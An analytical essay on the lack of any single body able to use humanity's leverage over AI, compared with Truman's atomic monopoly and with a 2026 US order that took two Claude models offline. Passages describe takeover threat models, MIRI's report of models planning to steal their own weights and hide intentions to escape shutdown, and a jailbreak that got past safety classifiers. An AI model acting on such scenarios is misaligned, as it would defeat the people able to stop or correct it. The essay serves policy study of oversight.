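# The Absence of a Single Custodian of Humanity's Leverage over AI

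## Why it matters who can decide while AI still needs people

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that run on specialised chips in data centres, which are large buildings full of servers. People make the chips, build the data centres, generate the electricity and replace the parts that fail. AI systems cannot keep running or multiplying without this work. This physical dependence gives people leverage over AI, which is the ability to stop, slow or set conditions on AI systems by withholding something they need.

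No person or body holds enough of humanity's leverage over AI to decide for everyone. A few companies train the most capable models, other firms make the chips or own the data centres and power lines, and governments that distrust one another make the rules. AI's dependence on people may also be temporary, since companies are trying to automate much of the work that people now do for it. Humanity could therefore have the means to hold AI back, and limited time to use them, but nobody in a position to decide.

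### What AI systems need from people

Keeping the machines running takes a lot of work. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. The job stopped an average of 2.3 times a day for every 1,000 servers, and hardware failures caused 78% of the stoppages. A cluster of 4,000 servers failing at that rate would stop about nine times a day. Many stoppages can be fixed without physical repair. According to *Leto* (2026), restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of the failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and 73% in a separate study of 256 GPUs. But some parts fail permanently. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor.

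Data centres also need people to find spare parts. IT Brew's *Data centers face shortage of professionals with experience* describes how a transformer failed a test in Thanksgiving week of 2022 at one of the seven buildings that Kurt Bogle oversaw for NTT Global Data Centers. He had to find a replacement and arrange the swap without interrupting service. People with his experience are scarce. *US data center firms are struggling to fill technician vacancies* (Hale, 2026) reports that 53% of operators struggle to fill vacancies, up from 46%. Construction firms are short of workers too. Scripps News' *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* reports a 2026 survey in which 58% of construction firms said that data centre projects increase competition for workers.

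Data centres depend on power plants and chip factories. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, points out that people run the grid and manufacture its replacement parts, and that a GPU lasts only about five to seven years. Making a new one takes one of the most complicated supply chains in existence. Each step relies on a few key firms, the steps are spread across the world, and much of the expertise belongs to engineers who learned it on the job.

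### When the need would end

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, has tried to define the point at which AI would no longer need people. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes a population of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots behind them, that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Robots would have to repair the power supply and the buildings just to keep the systems running. To grow, the systems would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct more buildings and power sources. The window ends when AI systems become self-sufficient and people's leverage lapses.

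The period in which AI needs people would not end as soon as AI could do their work. Cotra writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that people might go on running a power plant even though an AI system could run it. She expects that stage to be short, because AI companies and chip makers would race to automate whatever they could, and she doubts that regulation or habit would delay them by more than a couple of years. She also expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure how replaceable the last few people are. That would make it hard to recognise the last safe moment to use humanity's leverage.

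Forecasters disagree sharply about how long AI will need people. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might arrive within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, puts the chance within 20 years at under 10%, gives 50 years as his median, and allows a 10–20% chance that it never happens. In their *Asterisk* debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, they differ most over robots. As Cotra understands it, factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and she suspects that these are of little use mainly because their "brains" are poor, which better AI would fix.

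Lee doubts that robot bodies will soon be good enough to replace human workers. He says that no robot hand matches a human one, and that a machine that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor will not replace a worker who lasts for decades. He estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to the hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable robots needed. He points to Starship's delivery robot, a box on wheels. Six years earlier he had written that such machines seemed about to appear everywhere, and they still have not.

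Lee and Cotra also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on that knowledge, and that more general systems could work it out by trial and error.

Lee's case rests on how slowly physical products have spread in the past, and Cotra's on AI improving fast enough to break that pattern. Neither has a count of the work that still needs people, though Cotra would like someone to make one. She guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee did not dispute the figure.

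The number of people an AI needs matters long before it reaches zero, because humanity could lose most of its leverage while AI still needs some people. Cotra argues that if a few thousand were enough, a small group whom an AI had coerced or won over would become a serious danger. Everyone else's refusal to work would then count for little. Lee thinks a few thousand is far too low, but he accepts that an AI could in theory direct a society of people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything.

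### Why dependence reassures some people

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler supposed that machines would treat people kindly because their existence depended on ours. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) opens with his remark. AI Impacts similarly argues that killing everyone would be suicide for an AI today, because the power grid and chip supply would fail without the people who run them. Such an AI could try to acquire the missing skills first, but it would have to test them, and people would notice an AI making its own semiconductors much more easily than one lying about its aims.

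Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research institute RAND, came to a compatible view after his team set out to describe how AI could exterminate humanity. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* he lists four things the AI would need, including the ability to keep operating without human support. Scribner (2026), in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, quotes President Trump's shorter version, an assurance that we "always have something to stop them".

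All this gives an AI with long-term plans a reason to keep people alive for now, but not a reason to leave them in charge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders expect smarter-than-human AI to end in human extinction, makes this argument on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, they expect an AI to "piggyback on human infrastructure", using existing computers, factories and laboratories to build better ones until it no longer needs ours. Cotra also finds it plausible that AI systems could take control of the world while still relying on people for key physical tasks.

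AI Impacts considered something like this and thought it would be hard to do, since the AI would need the cooperation of many people across many countries. A reader commented that the post overstated the obstacles because it made no effort to look at the problem as an AI determined to solve it would. The objection has some merit, since people in all those countries already run the grid and the factories for wages, without asking who the final customer is.

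Aydin Mohseni has put the question into mathematics. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, treats people and AI as two parties bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. Let θ stand for the AI's independence: 0 if it can produce nothing without people, 1 if it loses nothing without them. An AI that cares nothing for people will give up at most the fraction 1 − θ of the resources to keep their cooperation, because that is the fraction of its output that their cooperation is worth. People may also be able to do damage if the bargaining fails, and γ is that damage as a fraction of what the AI could produce at best. If people need a share x of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI, their leverage can secure it only when

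x < 1 − θ + γ.

Suppose people need a tenth of total output and can do no damage. A deal that gives them their tenth is possible while the AI would lose half its output without them, but not once it would lose only a twentieth. The inequality also gives only the most that people could get. Even if the AI depended on them completely, an AI that bargained well enough could give them just enough to keep them working.

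Lo and Zhao, who model humans and AI as two evolving populations, get a similar result. In their model, as long as AI systems cannot recover from breakdowns by themselves, AI never drives the human population to zero, though that population may still decline. Both results come from models, and Mohseni assumes rather than proves that independence grows with capability. Still, in both models AI's dependence on people "gives humans time", in Mohseni's words, and that time helps only if people use it.

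### Two uses of leverage

An emergency stop shuts down a particular system that is doing harm. In Hall's September 2026 *Scientific American* article, *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Vermeer says that in the simplest case, where a company controls the servers, "you literally unplug a cable". A conditional slowdown holds back AI development in general until developers meet stated safety conditions. Hall also reports a call in that direction from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier lab Anthropic, who had just written about the need to slow AI progress. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run rival companies, quickly backed him.

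Shutting down a harmful AI system and slowing AI development require different people to agree. Whoever runs the servers can shut the system down, and the harm gives them a reason to do it. A slowdown has to bind every lab that might otherwise pull ahead, and it costs all of them money for months with no particular culprit to blame. Mohseni's model includes a decision of this kind, in which people may halt the move to more independent AI if they expect a worse bargain afterwards, but only while they still have leverage. The model treats humans as a single party making that decision, but no such party exists in reality.

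### The argument, and what would count as a custodian

The worry about the missing decision-maker comes down to five steps:

1. AI's physical dependence gives people leverage over it.
2. Leverage counts only if someone can decide to use it.
3. In 1945–49 one government, which held every atomic bomb, could decide what to do with its advantage.
4. Today nobody holds enough of the leverage over AI to do the same.
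5. Competition makes each holder of a part unwilling to use that part.

So the window may pass with the leverage unused.

*Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks who the "we" would be. Its author wrote it after British foreign-policy officials had asked whether people could simply unplug a dangerous AI. The essay points out that people also come to depend on AI. Those whose livelihoods and comforts rely on a system have a reason to fight its removal, and the rest face the familiar difficulty of getting many parties to give something up for a shared benefit.

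Mohseni gives a reason to think that scattered leverage is weak. If an AI can buy the same input from any of several groups, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. Only someone who controls a chokepoint, an input that the AI cannot get elsewhere, has any real hold over it. But a coalition could control a chokepoint jointly. The argument is most open to challenge here, because part-holders who managed to act together would satisfy the second step without a single ruler. A chokepoint is also dangerous because everyone who does not control it has to hope that its owner treats them decently.

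MIRI makes the bluntest case for the fifth step. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that today's most powerful models run in corporate data centres and that it is hard to get companies to turn off their revenue streams. When companies caught models planning to steal their own weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model), they dismissed each case on the grounds that the AI was too incompetent to succeed or the test was too contrived. MIRI adds that a smart enough AI would hide its intentions and escape before anyone tried to shut it down.

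The evidence here comes from companies that dismissed warnings in which nobody was hurt. A system visibly causing harm would put far more pressure on its owner, so MIRI's point about revenue is a stronger reason to doubt that a company would slow down than to doubt that it would make an emergency stop. The point still applies to emergency stops, though. Vermeer, who is much less worried than MIRI about extinction, told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned" for using a kill switch, even where building one would be trivial, because a shutdown carries competitive and operational costs.

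A custodian is a person or body that holds enough of humanity's leverage over AI to matter, has the right to use it, and can decide to do so. Owning a piece of the machinery does not by itself make someone a custodian.

Reach is how much the actor controls. A lab can switch off its own servers, but anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough chips can run the model elsewhere. Vermeer calls stopping AI on a global scale "an almost impossible thing to do".

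An actor has authority when its orders are lawful and others obey them. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI that had escaped its operator.

Willingness is whether the actor is prepared to accept the losses that come with acting. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, told Hall that people would have to judge when pulling the lever was warranted, possibly before they had all the information.

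## The United States and the atomic bomb, 1945–1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945, when it tested the first one, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. For the last year of that monopoly, a written policy left the decision to use the bombs to President Harry Truman alone. His case is therefore evidence of what a single custodian does with a large advantage.

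Truman's position took three years to settle because control of a weapon has several parts: possession of the bombs, authority to order an attack, and the ability to carry one out, which requires working bombs and the crews and aircraft to deliver them. Between 1945 and 1949, different people or institutions usually held these parts.

### How the decision came to rest with the President

Truman had little to do with the order to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb programme, wrote it, and Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, approved it on 25 July 1945. According to The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, Truman never approved it in writing. Groves later described the President's part as a decision "not to upset the existing plans". In the War Department's *Memo for General Carl Spaatz* (1945), the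 Army listed four target cities and told its air commander to keep bombing them as more bombs became ready, with no end point.

Truman took personal control of the decision to use atomic bombs on 10 August, the day after Nagasaki. Groves had told General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, that another bomb would be ready for the first good weather after 17 or 18 August. Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to release the bomb "without express authority from the President". Wellerstein (2018), in *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)*, pairs the memo with the diary of Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, who heard Truman tell the cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was "too horrible".

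From that day, dropping another bomb required an order from Truman, whereas previously the bombing would have continued unless someone intervened. He had not ruled out giving that order. *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (Unredacted, 2017) describes a British report that he was considering a third bomb hours before he received Japan's surrender.

The new rule covered dropping a bomb but not moving one towards the Pacific. According to the George C. Marshall Foundation's *Not to Be Released ... Without Express Authority from the President* (2023), Groves had Marshall's agreement to hold the third shipment until noon on 13 August. When the deadline came, he could reach neither Marshall nor Stimson, and neither he nor Marshall's deputy believed they had the authority to wait any longer. Groves held the material back anyway and sent word to Marshall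 that he was "exceeding" his instructions. Two days later Truman barred officials from releasing information about the bomb without his specific approval, in an order reproduced in a State Department file.

Congress rejected a bill that the Army had helped draft and passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which created a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission owned all the fissionable material in the country, meaning the uranium and plutonium used to make bombs, and every plant that could produce enough of it for a weapon. Truman had to transfer all existing bombs and bomb parts to the Commission. Nobody else could lawfully make a bomb, and anyone who passed on its secrets in order to harm the United States could face the death penalty. The Commission itself could make bombs only with the President's express consent, which he had to renew at least once a year. The armed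 services could appeal to him against the Commission's actions, and his decision was final.

The Act did not settle who could order an attack. It allowed the President to have the Commission deliver weapons to the armed forces, but *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, points out that this concerns custody, not use. Truman's control over use therefore rested on the fact that the military did not have the bombs. In November 1950 his White House announced that "by law" only the President could authorise an atomic attack, but no such law existed.

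The military tried to change the arrangement. In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Alex Wellerstein (2025) describes a White House meeting on 21 July 1948, about a month into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, at which James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, asked for custody of the whole stockpile. Forrestal argued that split control could cause confusion and delay in a surprise attack, and that crews needed to handle the weapon before they used it. He added that the services could spread the bombs out, ready for the President's order, and help to improve the designs. David Lilienthal, who chaired the Commission, answered that only its staff had the expertise to look after the bombs safely, and that the real issue was whether civilians or soldiers should control them.

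Truman was hostile to the request from the start. He told the group that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it killed women, children and unarmed people. Kenneth Royall, the Secretary of the Army, objected that spending 98% of the atomic energy money on weapons made no sense if the country was not going to use them. Two days later Truman told his cabinet that he had refused. In a public statement on 24 July (Truman Library, 1948), he said that custody of atomic weapons belonged with "the civil authorities".

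Most of the vivid detail in this account comes from Lilienthal, who won the argument and thought his opponents performed dreadfully. His notes, in the National Security Archive's *Meeting with the President* (1948), are partisan, but he began dictating them as soon as he got back to his office. They also record that the law already let the President hand over weapons in an emergency, which helped Lilienthal's side because Truman could refuse in 1948 and still hand them over later. Truman used that power sparingly. Even during the Korean War he let the armed forces hold no more than nine complete bombs, which he sent to Guam from 1951.

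While the services were pressing for custody, Royall also asked who could order an attack. In May 1948 he wrote that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, might do so "on their own initiative", or that the decision might belong to the President or another part of the government. Nearly three years after Hiroshima, the State Department replied that the question had never officially come before it. *NSC-30, "United States Policy on Atomic Warfare"*, from The President and the Bomb, quotes a State Department official, Edmund Gullion, who could not see who would have the authority except the President, the National Security Council and the Joint Chiefs. He evidently did not assume that one person would decide alone.

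The National Security Council, which advises the President on foreign and military policy, answered Royall in a paper of September 1948 known as NSC-30. The President was to decide on the use of atomic weapons "when he considers such decision to be required". The Council also advised against deciding in advance whether or when to use them. Its members feared that any American hesitation, if Moscow heard of it, might provoke the attack they wanted to prevent. Truman approved the paper only tacitly.

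Leaving everything open until a crisis was risky. John Hickerson, who ran European affairs at the State Department, warned that poor planning could force the President into a decision on "a very few hours' notice". In a memo the same month, his colleague George Allen (1948) wrote that the public would not accept American deaths that a shorter war could prevent, and might force the use of the bomb "even if the chief executive were inclined against it".

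Truman's control over custody of the bombs mattered most while the rule that the president decides on their use was still weak. In 1946 General Hoyt Vandenberg, who was planning the force that would carry the bombs, wrote only that the order would come from a very high level, "probably by the President". Under Eisenhower and later presidents, the armed forces took possession of almost the whole arsenal, but presidents kept the right to decide. By then everyone involved accepted the rule.

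### Britain's veto and Britain's uranium

For part of the American monopoly, Britain had a say in the bomb's use. In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), President Franklin Roosevelt and the British Prime Minister, Winston Churchill, promised that neither country would use the bomb against anyone else "without each other's consent". They also set up a Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian to oversee the joint work. The committee's minutes for 4 July 1945 (Combined Policy Committee, 1945) record Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson stating that the British government agreed to the bomb's use against Japan. *Britain and Hiroshima* (2023) describes this as "blanket consent", so the Americans did not have to ask again before bombing Nagasaki.

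Britain had consented only to the bomb's use against Japan. Until January 1948, Truman would on paper have needed British consent again to use it against the Soviet Union. Few Americans knew this, and according to the International Churchill Society (2013), Congress did not learn of the agreement until 1947.

Two senators, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, then pressed to have the clause removed. Forrestal recorded their meeting that November with Robert Lovett, the second-ranking official at the State Department, in *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense*. Lovett explained that the British had wanted the clause partly because they feared Britain would suffer the reprisals if the Americans used the bomb in a European war.

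The same conversation turned to uranium, because the American monopoly depended on foreign ore. The United States, Britain and Canada bought the ore jointly through the Combined Development Trust, and the richest source was the Belgian Congo. Britain had a stock of about 3,250 tons that the Americans wanted for their own bombs. Britain needed American money, and Congress was about to consider the Marshall Plan, which would provide aid for rebuilding Europe. Vandenberg said that if the negotiators did not get what Lovett had outlined, he would have to propose conditions on the aid to England.

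Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State*, told Congress's atomic energy committee on 21 January that an informal arrangement, which did not need Senate approval, had ended the consent clause. The United States would receive all of the Congo's uranium output for two years, 250 tons that had been on their way to Britain, and most of the British stock beyond what Britain's own programme needed to operate. The British negotiators had arrived with Cabinet instructions not to give up "a single pound". Lovett credited the change to frank talk about the needs of Western security. He did not mention the aid. Forrestal's memo does not show whether the senator's threat reached London, but the British already knew that the United States was paying for their recovery.

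Britain had held a legal veto over the use of the bomb and a large stock of the material for making it. It gave up both in a single negotiation with the United States, whose money and protection it needed. The American monopoly was therefore less complete in 1945 than it looked, and became more complete later because the United States could pressure Britain. Truman still had to treat Britain as an ally whose wishes counted. In 1950 he told Clement Attlee, Churchill's successor, that he wished to keep him informed of any change that might lead to the bomb's use, a much weaker promise than the one in the Quebec Agreement.

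### How many bombs there were

Truman had very few bombs to decide about. Published counts differ, so the table gives two for the end of each year. One is the American government's declassified series, and the other comes from Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, who published widely used estimates in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2006 and later adopted lower figures.

| Year | US government | Norris and Kristensen (2006) |
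|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The number of bombs also overstates what the Air Force could have done with them. *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), by the historian David Alan Rosenberg, reports that in mid-1948 none of the fifty bombs was assembled and that assembling one took 39 men more than two days. Only about thirty B-29 bombers, all in a single group in New Mexico, could carry them. Any attack on the Soviet Union would therefore have needed days of preparation, and the United States could not have kept up repeated attacks for long. Even in April 1950, when the country had many more bombs, the National Security Council's *NSC 68* expressed doubt that an atomic attack would make the Soviet Union ask for terms or keep its army out of Western Europe.

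Truman did not formally learn how many atomic bombs the United States had until April 1947, when the new Commission told him. In October 1946 he had told his staff that he doubted there were more than half a dozen, though he thought that would be enough to win a war. *Atomic Shield* (1969), the Commission's official history by Richard Hewlett and Francis Duncan, describes how the commissioners gave him the figure aloud because they had kept it out of their written report, and how much it shocked him. For the first twenty months of the monopoly, Truman alone had the right to order an attack but had no reliable idea how large an attack he could order, so the tight secrecy around the stockpile weakened his control over policy.

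### What the United States did with its monopoly

The most visible use came during the Berlin crisis. In June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the land routes to the western half of the city, and the Western powers began to supply it by air. In July the United States sent about sixty B-29s to bases in Britain. The B-29 was widely known as the aircraft that had bombed Hiroshima, and Washington let others infer that these planes could carry atomic bombs, though they could not. The Commission still held the bombs in the United States, and that same month Truman refused to transfer them to the military. In September, officers briefed him on plans to store bombs in Britain, which would save ten days in an emergency.

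It is hard to tell whether the bluff worked. Stalin did not lift the blockade until May 1949, and by then the airlift had shown that it could supply the city through a winter. He may also have known how weak the threat was, since Donald Maclean, then a British secretary of the Combined Policy Committee, was a Soviet spy. But Soviet forces only harassed the transport aircraft and did not try to shoot them down, which they could have done if they had not feared war.

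American officials believed that the bomb protected Europe. The Council argued in NSC-30 that any security Western Europe felt came largely from the bomb, which it described as being "under American trusteeship". The word "trusteeship" reflected officials' view that the United States, although it owned the bomb outright, was keeping it on behalf of countries that could not defend themselves. Of those countries, only Britain had any formal say in its use, and that ended in January 1948.

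Truman made few other demands backed by the atomic monopoly. Some Americans urged preventive war before the Soviet Union could build its own bomb, but he did not pursue it. The Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed at the United Nations. The clearest concessions of 1947–48 came from an ally, Britain. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, American nuclear diplomacy in the year and a half before the Berlin blockade was directed more at Britain than at the Soviet Union.

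The monopoly also ended sooner than Washington expected. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency put the most probable date of the first Soviet bomb at mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one the next month. According to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive traces of the explosion, but some senior officials still "did not believe, or did not want to believe" the result. Policymakers who thought they had four more years had less reason to press their advantage, though nothing in Truman's record suggests he would have used the bomb more aggressively if he had known.

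### Did it bring any gain?

Historians have argued about this for sixty years, partly because they look for different kinds of gain. Gar Alperovitz's *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965) opened the modern dispute by arguing that American leaders put off a confrontation with Stalin over Eastern Europe until they had the bomb, and that their wish to impress him helped explain its use on Japan. On this reading, they tried to exploit the monopoly from its first day. Groves described a President who simply let existing plans run, which makes it harder to see Truman as the author of such a scheme, although Alperovitz gives James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, a large part in it.

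Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon* (1980) puts more emphasis on how little the bomb achieved. Byrnes went to London in September 1945 hoping that the bomb would make the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, easier to negotiate with. Molotov jokingly asked whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and the conference ended without agreement. Herken argues that Americans overestimated both the weapon's diplomatic power and how long secrecy could protect it. Events in 1948 further support his argument. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February and the Berlin blockade began in June, while only the United States had the bomb.

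Marc Trachtenberg sees a gain that Herken's test would miss. In *A Constructed Peace* (1999) he argues that the monopoly let the Western powers go ahead with a West German state against fierce Soviet opposition, when their armies in Europe were too weak to stop a Soviet advance. Stalin knew that a general war would expose his cities to atomic attack and that he could not reply in kind. Trachtenberg's earlier *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) showed that American leaders became much more nervous about the risk of war once the Soviet Union had the bomb.

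Trachtenberg and Herken do not flatly contradict each other. Molotov could laugh off a hint about the bomb at a conference, while Stalin might still have avoided war for fear of it. The two historians differ on how much weight to give events that did not happen. Trachtenberg has to show that Soviet forces would have done more in 1948 without the American atomic monopoly, but exhaustion after a war that had killed over twenty million Soviet people would also explain much of their caution. Herken's evidence is easier to check because a failed conference leaves minutes, but it is less informative about deterrence, which could work without leaving such records.

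Wellerstein concludes that Truman hated the bomb, and this was clear after the meeting at which Forrestal asked for custody. Earlier that spring Truman had told the commissioners, "I certainly don't want to have to use them again, ever." He said much the same at a press conference in July 1949 (Truman Library, 1949). Wellerstein thinks this dread explains why the President kept the bombs away from the military and why he left the policy vague for so long, since he did not want to think about when he would use them.

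In September 1948 Truman told military leaders that he prayed he would never have to make the decision to use the atomic bomb, but that no one should doubt he would make it if he had to. His distaste for the bomb did not slow production. The Commission tested better designs in the Pacific that spring, and the stockpile more than tripled in the following year, according to government figures. Truman was willing to keep the advantage and let it grow while trying never to use it.

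A custodian can evidently exist and leave most of its power unused. Some of Truman's reasons for restraint were admirable, and others were accidental, the result of a small stockpile and bad information. The outcome also depended heavily on his character. Under the same rules, a President who shared Royall's or Forrestal's view of the bomb could have quickly given the weapons to the Air Force, and NSC-30 left the President free to order an attack. No one in the system Truman built could formally overrule him after Britain's veto ended.

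### The limits of the nuclear comparison

Several writers argue that the history of the bomb is a poor guide to AI. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, rely mainly on the number of people involved. By their count, companies around the world built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, and governments built two. No government has a monopoly on the chips, talent or know-how, so none could restrict AI as Congress restricted uranium. AI is also easier to copy. Moving a reactor or a bomb across a border is a large operation that intelligence agencies can spot, but anyone can download an open model and cheaply remove its safeguards through further training.

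They also see no equivalent in AI of the line between peaceful and military nuclear work. A country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so inspectors know what to look for. But the same AI system that helps a chemist design a drug might help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They conclude that governments should agree on how to behave with AI instead of trying to contain it.

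Klyman and Piliero's figure of 51 models includes many that were nowhere near the most capable, so it exaggerates how widely power over the most advanced AI is spread. They make an exception for computing power, saying that the United States and China hold more than two thirds of the world's supply and that a few countries make the chips needed to train advanced models. Even so, that power is divided between two rival states and a number of companies, whereas one government held the atomic monopoly, and AI has no counterpart to the Commission's ownership of every plant.

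The Modern War Institute adds that weather aircraft could detect a Soviet bomb within days of its explosion, but there may be no such signal when a rival builds an AI that surpasses people at everything. It also notes that a bomb has no aims of its own. Truman had to control generals and scientists, but whoever controls advanced AI may also have to control a system that could outwit them.

Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic draw the opposite lesson in The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025), arguing that the United States needs one clear federal regulator for AI, as it had for nuclear energy. Their model is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let private companies into the nuclear business under federal oversight. But Washington already owned the material and the plants in 1954, so it could let companies in on its own terms. An AI regulator would have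 to take powers over property and products that companies already have.

The critics are right that nobody can copy the Commission's monopoly for AI, but that monopoly is the reason to look at the case, because it separates the effect of having one decision-maker from the effect of everything else. Klyman and Piliero's account of scattered control supports the worry that no custodian exists today, though it doesn't show whether a custodian would do what people hope.

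Another difference is that after 10 August 1945 Truman could hold the bomb back by giving no order to use it, as he did for the rest of the decade. People who want to hold back AI have to intervene, because companies will go on building it until somebody makes them stop. Their position is closer to Truman's in July 1945, when the bombing would go ahead unless he stopped it.

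## The US order that took two Claude models offline in June 2026

On the evening of 12 June 2026, US Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that forced it to withdraw its best models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within hours, no customer anywhere could use them. Lutnick lifted the restrictions 18 days later. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. The government never possessed the two models, but for those 18 days it had something like custody of them.

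### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code that exploits them. Fable 5 had strong safeguards, and anyone could use it. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Mythos 5 does this work better than all but the most skilled human experts.

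Much of Fable 5's protection comes from classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch each exchange and block requests that look harmful. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets around such safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests heavily in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding on to the administration.

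An official told Axios that the administration sent the letter because it had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) summarises a similar account from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model and Anthropic refused. The company did not mention such a request in its statement that night.

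The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. According to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), it required the company, "until further notice", to obtain a licence before supplying either model to any foreign person anywhere. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic faced financial and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

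Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, Americans included, because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Lutnick had not ordered a worldwide shutdown. Anthropic's older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Reddie suggests the complete shutdown may also have had a political purpose.

### The stated reason

Lutnick did not say in his letter what the danger was. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Sacks said the same jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

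Anthropic later tested the claim and reported that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tried, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If that is right, the order took two models off the market for something other models would still do. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and its first statement had not mentioned the exploit code.

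There is less evidence from the government's side. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, testified to a House committee (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised the alarm. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the body that makes such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That finding is hard to reconcile with an emergency, although only Anthropic has reported it.

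Officials may have had other motives. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* passes on a report that they suspected Chinese users had reached the models. The official who spoke to Axios said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. On that account, the shutdown gave the government time to prepare, but the value of that delay still depends on whether attackers could have used another model instead, which Anthropic's tests were meant to settle.

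### The law behind the letter

American export rules cover technology as well as goods. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The Bureau normally writes its rules after public consultation, but it can also notify a single company, through an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence from that moment on. It had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

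*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies the two powers that Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the Bureau require a licence where goods or technology might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

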